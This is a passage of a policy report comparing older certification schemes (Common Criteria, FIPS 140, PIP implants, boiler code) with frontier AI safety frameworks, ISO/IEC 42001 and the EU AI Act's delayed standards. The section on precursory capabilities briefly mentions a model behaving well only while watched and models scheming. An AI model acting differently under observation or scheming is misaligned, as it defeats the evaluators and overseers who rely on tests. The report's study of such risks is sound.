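Lipner says that independent researchers in the late 1990s found evaluated products no more resistant to attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American scheme itself concluded that evaluating whole operating systems did not provide enough security to justify the cost. It replaced these broad evaluations with prescribed tests of specific features, which are easier to run consistently. But Patel, who evaluated products at one accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021, says the tests try one feature at a time, so nobody checks how features interact. Patel also says that evaluators test some features more thoroughly because they are easier to reach, and that the certificate does not record which ones. Patel makes no claim about how often each problem occurs.

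Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former NSA general counsel, reviewed this history for a Microsoft series on lessons for AI. His *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* calls security standards backed by testing the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found, but "at best a partial success". Microsoft's overview of the series, which has the same title, reports his view that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. He and the other experts in the series think such choices are hard to undo later. The Orange Book, for example, was designed around military secrecy labels, and companies and researchers spent years on features that few customers wanted.

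Other assessments of the schemes are more favorable. Smith, a researcher interviewed in *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007), said that evaluation does produce more secure products and that companies' real question is whether it is worth the money. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, one of the Common Criteria's best-known critics, told Route Fifty for *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but not cost-effective. RAND goes further and looks to seven security compliance frameworks, from US industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, as models for protecting frontier AI companies.

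The critics and defenders therefore disagree less than it first appears, since few on either side think evaluation was useless or cheap. The Common Criteria succeeded most clearly in sparing companies repeated evaluations. It probably also improved security, but only a little for the price. This is fairly discouraging for a merger meant to improve safety, because recognition in 31 countries does not make a weak test stronger.

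### Cryptographic modules

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. Under a programme that began in 1995, accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. The programme has a narrower task than the Common Criteria, and many of its requirements are unusually exact because testers can check definitively whether a module computes an encryption algorithm correctly.

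Validating a cryptographic module is still slow. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) puts the average validation under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, at 12 to 18 months. Approval can therefore be slow even with a precise standard and accredited laboratories. The paper gives no average for the programme's early years, so it does not show whether the queue has grown. NIST published its first standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers in August 2024. At the current average, a company that submitted a finished module that day would have been approved between August 2025 and February 2026.

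Delays and gaps in one scheme can also hold up another. The American Common Criteria scheme requires a separate NIST certificate for each encryption algorithm a product claims to use, if NIST offers one. Patel describes products that stall because the certificate covers a different processor or an earlier version of the code. The laboratory cannot fix this by running its own test. AI rules that made one certificate depend on several others could easily create the same problem.

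The programme requires companies to publish a document describing how each module works, which has had the side effect of helping outsiders find flaws that the approval process missed. Janovsky and colleagues cite researchers who found critically flawed random-number generators by reading these documents. Flawed random numbers can let an attacker guess a secret key.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants across Europe with the CE mark, a declaration that a product meets EU requirements. European law required an independent certifier to approve the company's quality system and, later, its design documents. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, in 1997. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French inspectors visited the factory and found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial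 silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland had to check that PIP's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants met the legal requirements, and return periodically to see whether the company still followed them. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

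The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, did not routinely have to open an implant and test the gel. In a German patient's case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. What counts as enough evidence is open to argument, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

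The certifier had broadly checked a description of the product and the process for making it, but PIP made something else. Chemically testing implants bought from a hospital or comparing silicone purchases with sales might have exposed the fraud. EU legislators drew roughly this conclusion, and the medical device regulation they passed in 2017 requires certifiers to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

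A certificate for an AI company's management system has the same weakness, because the auditor examines procedures rather than models. A safety evaluation can have it too if the developer gives the evaluator one version of a model and sells another. The evaluator needs a way to confirm that the two are the same, even when no one suspects dishonesty. But the PIP case does not show that separate specialists would have done better, because specialists who announced their visits and tested no gel would probably have missed the fraud too.

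### The boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state wrote rules for boiler construction in 1907, and other states began to write their own, so manufacturers faced different requirements for the same boiler. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a common code, which it published in 1915. States then wrote the code into law. Inspectors working for states or insurance companies check boilers during manufacture and again once they are in use. In 1919 the chief inspectors formed a national board, partly so that states would accept boilers that another state's inspectors had approved.

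Engineers often credit the ASME boiler code with ending an era of frequent explosions. Histories of the code commonly report at least 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910. Serious explosions later became rare, even though boilers ran at much higher pressures. If the code was responsible, this would be the best example of a shared standard and independent inspection making a dangerous technology safe.

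The timing fits, but much else changed in the same decades. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, so fewer people worked beside a boiler. Steel improved, and welding replaced riveted seams. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, long before the code existed. A raw count of explosions is also hard to interpret without the number of boilers in use, and early counts probably depended on what insurers and newspapers recorded. A better test would compare accident rates per boiler between states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late.

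There is still good reason to think the code helped, though the historical totals are not enough to show how much. Engineers knew some of the main causes of explosions, such as thin plates, poor seams and faulty safety valves, and the code set requirements for each. Inspectors could measure a plate, and a plate that was thick enough one year would be thick enough for the same pressure the next.

To keep the code current, ASME now publishes a new edition every two years. Between editions, it issues "code cases", which allow new materials or methods before the main text covers them. An AI standard could use a similar arrangement for its more stable parts, though probably not for capability tests.

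### What the cases can show

These four cases are not a random sample. PIP is famous because it was a scandal, and the boiler code because people regard it as a triumph. Historians write less about testing schemes that worked tolerably well for decades. A failure rate of three in four therefore can't be used to estimate how often mergers go wrong. None of the cases includes a comparison with the same industry under a separate testing track. The Orange Book's evaluators were also government staff rather than a standards body, so some of the trouble began before any merger.

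The cases are more useful for showing how particular failures happen than for estimating how often mergers fail. A certificate that covers only one version loses its value whenever the product changes, and an inspector who announces every visit gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Evaluators who work separately from standards bodies could make the same mistakes.

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. A boiler or a breast implant can stay on the market for years with little change, and even the security products in these cases mostly changed more slowly than frontier models do now. A wait of 12 to 18 months is a nuisance for an encryption module, but a frontier model could have several successors by then. Microsoft draws a related distinction from its eight case studies. In aviation, medicines and nuclear power, strict testing before release gives strong assurance but costs a lot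 and adapts slowly. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing use more adaptive arrangements, in which a test may mainly inform decisions about risk rather than trigger enforcement. Frontier models change as quickly as anything in the second group, but some of their possible harms are serious enough to justify testing as strict as in the first.

An AI testing scheme could easily avoid at least one of the older schemes' mistakes. In 2006, GAO recommended that the American programme consider publishing summary figures on the flaws its evaluations found and the fixes that followed. Such figures need not reveal any company's secrets. A new scheme could require them in its first contracts, before confidentiality agreements made them hard to collect.

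## How far AI safety frameworks and existing standards ask for the same things

Merging two sets of rules saves work only where both require the same work. The Common Criteria spared companies a second evaluation because American and European evaluators had been examining the same products for similar reasons. Frontier AI developers also face both international standards and their own safety rules, but these overlap less than their headings suggest.

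Developers set out their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A typical framework lists a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each, a level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them at any time.

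### The Oxford comparison

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on managing risk. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which covers risks of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It also draws on a guide to safety in standards and on the risk standard for medical devices. It mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard covers a whole management system and managing risk is only one part of it.

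| Step | Risk management standards | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the system | Top management is accountable, a separate body oversees it, and the work gets enough resources | Named officers or groups decide; most say little about resources |
| Choosing criteria | Decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood | Capability thresholds, mostly in words and with few reasons given |
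| Identifying risks | Search broadly for sources of risk and possible harms | Mostly a fixed list of severe risks |
| Analysing risks | Use several methods and estimate severity and likelihood | Mainly test the model |
| Evaluating risks | Compare the estimate with the criteria | Compare the model's capabilities with the thresholds |
| Treating risks | Choose safeguards, justify them and assess the remaining risk | List safeguards specific to AI, with less on how to implement them |

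Each step in the frameworks has a counterpart in the standards, but the work involved often differs. The frameworks include several practices that the general standards lack or rarely mention, such as outside stress-testing, channels for reporting serious incidents and staged model releases. Under some frameworks, companies also save effort by running a quick check on every model and a full evaluation only if the check finds warning signs. The standards ask companies to define risk and record the limits of their knowledge, but the frameworks seldom ask for either.

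AI safety frameworks and existing standards differ most in how they relate test scores to levels of risk. Aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A frontier framework usually describes a frightening scenario and a capability that might lead to it. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, then under the standards, the developer would need to estimate how likely someone is to cause an outbreak with its help, and how many people might die. The frameworks rarely explain how to derive these estimates from the test score. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that the same threshold level may represent different amounts of risk for biological weapons and automated AI research.

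The standards do not solve this problem either, because they require an estimate but leave the method to the company. A separate ISO standard describes techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Researchers have barely explored whether such techniques work for frontier AI. Adopting the standards would therefore be useful in making developers address the problem, but would not tell them how to solve it.

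Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches. Companies would justify their thresholds and connect them to severity and likelihood. They would say in advance when to bring in outside experts, assess risk both before and after applying safeguards, and state the possible consequences of each result, such as stopping development or withholding a release. The memo does not say which organisation should write these standards, so supporters of a merger and supporters of a separate track could both use its recommendations.

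The comparison is qualitative and covers only what companies publish. The memo acknowledges several times that a company may keep detailed risk estimates that its framework never mentions. The frameworks have also changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026, now promises regular reports that will assess the overall level of risk, explain whether the benefits justify it and, the company hopes, undergo independent review. This brings the policy closer to the standards, and Anthropic could do it without waiting for a committee. But the policy also moved away from the standards by relying more on general arguments for safety and less on a fixed set of safeguards for each level.

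### Tracing a biological-weapons test through five documents

One of the most common worries in the frameworks is "novice uplift", where AI allows people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). A developer about to release a model may want to know whether it has to test for this.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. It does not single out biological weapons. A developer that considers them a foreseeable misuse must address that risk, but chooses its own criteria and tests. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

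ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detail on how to manage a risk once someone has identified it. It tells organisations to consider how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep those measurements consistent, and how several risks might combine. It also recommends looking at public information on comparable systems, so a developer might notice that a competitor had found uplift in a similar model. But it is guidance, and it doesn't set a level of uplift that should delay a release.

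NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is similarly general. It asks organisations to evaluate safety regularly and to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, but each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The generative AI profile that NIST added in July 2024 names the danger explicitly, listing easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among twelve risks. It suggests that developers write a test plan before building highly capable models and check periodically for such capabilities. It also suggests setting minimum thresholds for approving a release, but doesn't propose any.

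Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic says that once a model reaches this threshold, it will keep protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" measures, which include filters on what the model may discuss and controls against theft of the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic makes this commitment whatever its competitors do.

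| Document | Names biological weapons? | Sets a threshold? | What it asks the developer to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No, the company sets its own criteria | Run a process for assessing risks and effects |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No | No, the company sets its own criteria | Follow guidance on measuring and treating risks |
| NIST framework | No | No, the organisation sets its own tolerance | Evaluate safety and decide whether to proceed |
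| NIST generative AI profile | Yes | No, but it suggests having one | Plan periodic tests for the capability |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Yes, in words | Maintain safeguards and argue that they are adequate |

Only the last two documents lead directly to a test for novice uplift, and neither specifies one. Anthropic says it cannot yet say very specifically in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. None of the five documents contains a finished test that a standards committee could adopt.

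OpenAI's threshold covers much the same danger in different words. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, quotes the threshold for the "High" level, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The post objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

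In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon with a model's help, and another 100 attempt it without. Ten succeed in the first group and two in the second. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is "significant" help under Anthropic's policy or "meaningful" help under OpenAI's. The result also depends on which tools the control group uses. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, so its control group should work without modern AI tools. If they use a current search engine with AI summaries, the model's contribution may appear smaller.

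The two companies could still agree on most of this trial, including the task, the number of participants, the tools each group may use and how to report the results. Each would then judge the results against its own threshold. A standards body could help them agree on methods, even if they never settled on a common threshold.

The trace also shows why developers do not have to run this particular test twice. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process, and a safety framework can supply part of it. An auditor could use the evaluators' report as evidence that Anthropic followed its own policy, and would not need to recruit another hundred novices.

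### What the developers' certificates cover

Several companies that build AI models have paid for audits against ISO/IEC 42001. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic (2025) announced one from the certification firm Schellman the following January. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes a certificate for its office assistant, and Microsoft obtained another for a service that offers AI models to business customers. Google also has a certificate, and IBM has one connected to its Granite models.

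| Company | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; the company lists the certificate among credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
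| IBM | The management system for the Granite models |

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy standards, SOC 2 audits and US government programmes. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists two further security and privacy standards, but neither source includes ISO/IEC 42001. This suggests that OpenAI is not certified to that standard, although public lists can be incomplete. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) cites ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as references that xAI considers in annual reviews, which is a much weaker commitment than an audit.

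Most of the certificates cover services that companies sell to other businesses, whose purchasing departments value them, while safety evaluations cover the models underlying those services. For example, Amazon's Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic. A customer who uses Claude through Bedrock benefits from an audit of how Amazon manages the service, but testing whether Claude could help make a weapon requires a separate evaluation.

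The results also look quite different. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that auditors examined governance, risk assessment, data, transparency, human oversight and suppliers, and for the second audit in a row found nothing to correct. Amazon's follow-up audit in November 2025 also had no findings. The published results do not show whether these companies manage AI very well or whether the standard is not very demanding for a large company with an experienced compliance department.

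Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's test results, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it applied them. Anthropic had already held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four months, but the certificate gave no information about how much the model helped people with this task.

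Later tests left more doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

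Some certifiers openly state the limits of their certificates. On a certificate issued to Google for quality management, under a different ISO standard, EY CertifyPoint states that it is not meant to give any assurance about the organisation's performance. A safety evaluator could reasonably attach a similar warning to a test result, but the evaluator has at least observed the model attempting the dangerous task.

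### Which work the two could share

AI safety frameworks and existing standards share several organisational requirements. Both ask for someone with authority over the release decision, a record of how that person reached it, a way for staff to report problems and a schedule for reviewing the rules. One audit could cover all of these, and several governments or customers could rely on it. Microsoft already tells customers that they can use Copilot's certificate in their own certification. This saves them some work, but they still need an assessor to examine how they use the product.

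Developers duplicate some paperwork partly because different authorities describe similar dangers differently. Anthropic, for example, says that laws such as California's define catastrophic risk with their own specific thresholds, and that it handles those requirements in separate compliance documents. Common definitions could also reduce this duplication without anyone changing a test.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the specialist evaluator Apollo Research, proposed that standards bodies write a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model must be able to tell when people are watching before it can choose to behave well only while they watch. Companies would cite the list in their frameworks in place of their own vague thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum,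 an industry group, would start the work, and ISO, the IEC or a national standards body would finish it, a form of staged transfer.

The proposal would make thresholds easier for outsiders to check, because a narrow skill is simpler to test than a general ability to cause catastrophe. But it depends on knowing which skills are necessary, and a model might cause the same harm using skills nobody listed. By Pistillo's account, for example, OpenAI's December 2023 framework did not cover scheming, which became a concern with the company's newer models within about a year. Pistillo wants regular updates to the list, but a standards committee would find it difficult to make them that quickly.

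Thresholds and test tasks are the parts that overlap too little to merge now. The general standards contain neither, so merging them would save no repeated work. Thresholds can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the fourth, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If a committee had started copying the February wording into a standard, that wording would have been out of date before or around the time the first ballot closed.

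It is much less clear how much money duplication wastes. Ziosi and colleagues did not try to measure it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that compliance would cost a small fraction of what companies spend on developing frontier models, but did not measure it. This is plausible for the largest companies. Belfield expected a single training run to cost billions of dollars before long, and $2 million of repeated assessments would be 0.2% of a $1 billion run. A smaller developer would feel the expense more. The money may matter less than the weeks a release is delayed, or the hours that a few scarce biosecurity experts spend answering the same question for different people.

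Developers could easily measure this repetition by recording the staff hours, outside fees and delay that each audit or evaluation caused, and marking which evidence they had already produced for someone else. A regulator could then see whether most of the repetition came from running tests or from rewriting the results. The trace suggests that rewriting accounts for more of it, at least for ISO/IEC 42001. If so, a common reporting format would save most of the time and money that a full merger would.

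Comparing documents cannot show whether either system prevents harm. Two companies could have identical rules on biological weapons, yet one could test with skilled biologists and the other with a short quiz. The American evaluators who applied the Orange Book all worked from the same text and still argued over it for years. Better evidence would come from what happened to actual models, such as whether audited developers fixed more of the weaknesses that outside testers found, or delayed releases after bad results more often, than unaudited developers did. Companies that volunteer for audits may be more careful to begin with, so a fair comparison would also follow the same developers before and after they adopted the standard.

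## How the European standards bodies have handled the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-documented attempt to place AI rules under existing standards bodies. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in general terms and relies on CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 committee to supply the technical detail. The committee missed its first deadline by more than a year, and EU legislators postponed the rules that depended on its work. Another part of the Act covers frontier models, and independent experts wrote a code of practice for that part in about nine months.

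### How the Act relies on standards

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or assisting the police. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify how accurate a CV-screening tool must be or how to measure its accuracy.

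The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. The European Commission asks the standards organisations for a standard, experts draft it, and national bodies comment and vote, much as they do at ISO. If the Commission approves the standard after reviewing it, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of proving that a company that follows the standard has not complied. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to find its own way of proving compliance.

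The Commission reviews drafts against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC for harmonised standards in general. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. These criteria suit dangerous-capability tests less well than tests of simple products such as kettles, because the result of a dangerous-capability test depends heavily on how skilled the evaluators are and how long they try. The Commission seems to apply the checklist flexibly, since the first standard it approved for the Act is about how a company organises itself.

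Using the existing bodies has not prevented duplication. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI, and CEN can adopt international standards in full. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management requirement but rejected it because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act concerns harm to people. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of the paperwork, but the certificate does not give it the legal presumption of conformity.

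### The missed deadlines

JTC 21 gave national officials its timetable in September 2025, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The table also includes later events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
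| February 2025 | The Commission reviews every draft |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with an August 2026 deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, and the postponement becomes law |
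| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

Even the revised deadline was too late to be much use. The main group of high-risk rules was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have received the standards at about the time they had to comply. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

JTC 21 told the officials that the work was highly complex and the first of its kind, that consensus took time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the Commission wanted standards on subjects with no established state of the art. About a dozen officials who reviewed the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, also found substantial problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they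 fitted together.

Some of the delay was outside the committee's control. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the experts began writing for a law that legislators were still changing. The first standard took about 38 months from the request, roughly as long as ISO/IEC 42001 took, but only 24 months from the final text of the law.

European standards have also been late on subjects other than AI. Smith describes a revision of a cement standard that has taken more than a decade. For some cybersecurity rules on radio equipment, manufacturers had no harmonised standard until 2025, and nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside certification instead of assessing their own products. The novelty of AI therefore probably explains only part of the delay.

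### The emergency measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC normally put a drafted standard through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In mid-October 2025 their technical boards shortened this procedure for the standards that were furthest behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". If the enquiry went well, national bodies would skip the formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version of the standard.

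CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's account of the dispute, reports that several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The accelerated drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Leaving experts out of the drafting could matter more for these subjects, particularly bias, than for a logging format.

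CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. Skipping the formal vote has precedent, since ISO and the IEC sometimes do the same. The small drafting group was a bigger departure from normal practice, because the working groups could comment on its drafts but apparently could not hold them back. Postponing the comments also risks publishing a standard with a known mistake, which would gain legal force if the Commission cited the standard without first insisting on a correction.

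The measures do not seem to have saved enough time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission and would probably go out for consultation in September. A 12-week enquiry starting that month would end between late November and late December, leaving almost no time to publish the standards in the fourth quarter. The first standard that JTC 21 completed went through a formal vote, so it is not evidence that skipping that vote works.

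### What was ready by December 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard for quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation. This last step took the Commission about three months, and most of the delay came earlier.

| Standard | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved, and cited three months later |
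| Risk management | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Taxonomy | In public consultation until 16 July |
| Computer vision | Consultation over, experts working through comments |
| Bias | With the Commission before consultation |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission before consultation |

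Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from 2 December, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. It was probably still the only one then, because many of the others had been in consultation over the summer.

EN 18286 describes how a provider should set up, document and maintain a quality management system for its AI, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. It gives no presumption that a particular product is accurate or secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", which overstates the effect of one standard covering one article.

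JTC 21 finished the quality management standard first, and that order may be more informative than the delay. The Commission had also asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, which involve testing how well a system works, but Danish Standards' list contained no general standard on either. This fits the earlier argument that committees are better suited to procedures and records than to tests. One finished standard is not much evidence, though, and the committee may have found the quality management text easier because ISO had already written something similar.

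### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Parliament approved amendments to the Act on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

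The law exempts a type of high-risk system that is already on sale when the rules start, as long as its provider does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched during the extra 16 months could therefore stay on the market afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Most AI products change often, so the effect of this exemption will depend on what authorities count as a significant change.

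Late standards were only one of the official reasons. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, legislators also cited late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The Act had required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by February 2026. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* dates the consultation on a draft to 19 May. Not knowing whether the rules apply is a more basic problem for a company than a missing standard. Member states were supposed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. JTC 21 had no control over the guidelines or the naming of authorities.

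Businesses also lobbied for more time. The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. SME United, an association of small businesses, supported the link. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wanted the two dates to be fixed, and telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. Civil society groups opposed reopening the Act at all, and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay.

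The final law fixed the dates, as CCIA Europe had asked, though its lobbying may not have decided the matter, since the Commission had already proposed the same dates as a backstop. The dates no longer depend on JTC 21's progress. The rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are missing, and they would not have started sooner if the committee had finished everything in 2026.

The missing standards were probably the strongest argument for postponement, but they did not make it unavoidable. The Act allows the Commission to write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Companies could also have complied without a standard, although with more expense and less certainty.

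Nobody published a proper estimate of how much the delay would harm the public. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical, but it did estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It would be hard to produce a matching estimate of the harm to people wrongly rejected by hiring or credit systems in the meantime, but without one it is impossible to say whether the postponement was worth it.

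### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the Commission was doing too little about it. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents made public.

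The complaint is difficult to check because much of the information is private. JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The Commission holds no official statistics, but it pointed to a committee questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. However, "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted to find out. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence if some experts can give far more time to the work than others.

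Industry doesn't control every important position. A representative of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this, with ANEC receiving about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions €366,000, for standards work on all subjects. The environmental organisation ECOS, by contrast, mostly watches the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

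Corporate Europe Observatory suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules require experts to declare they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. Although this is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, it does little to justify keeping employers' names secret.

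In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this did not extend to drafts or minutes, which have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might cover those documents too (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but by then the committee has settled many of the main choices.

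Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She wrote in her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. She still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to make their procedures more transparent. Two days later she publicised that request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). An Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, so the effect will depend on whether the Commission uses its influence over the standards bodies, which it helps to fund.

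### The code of practice for general-purpose models

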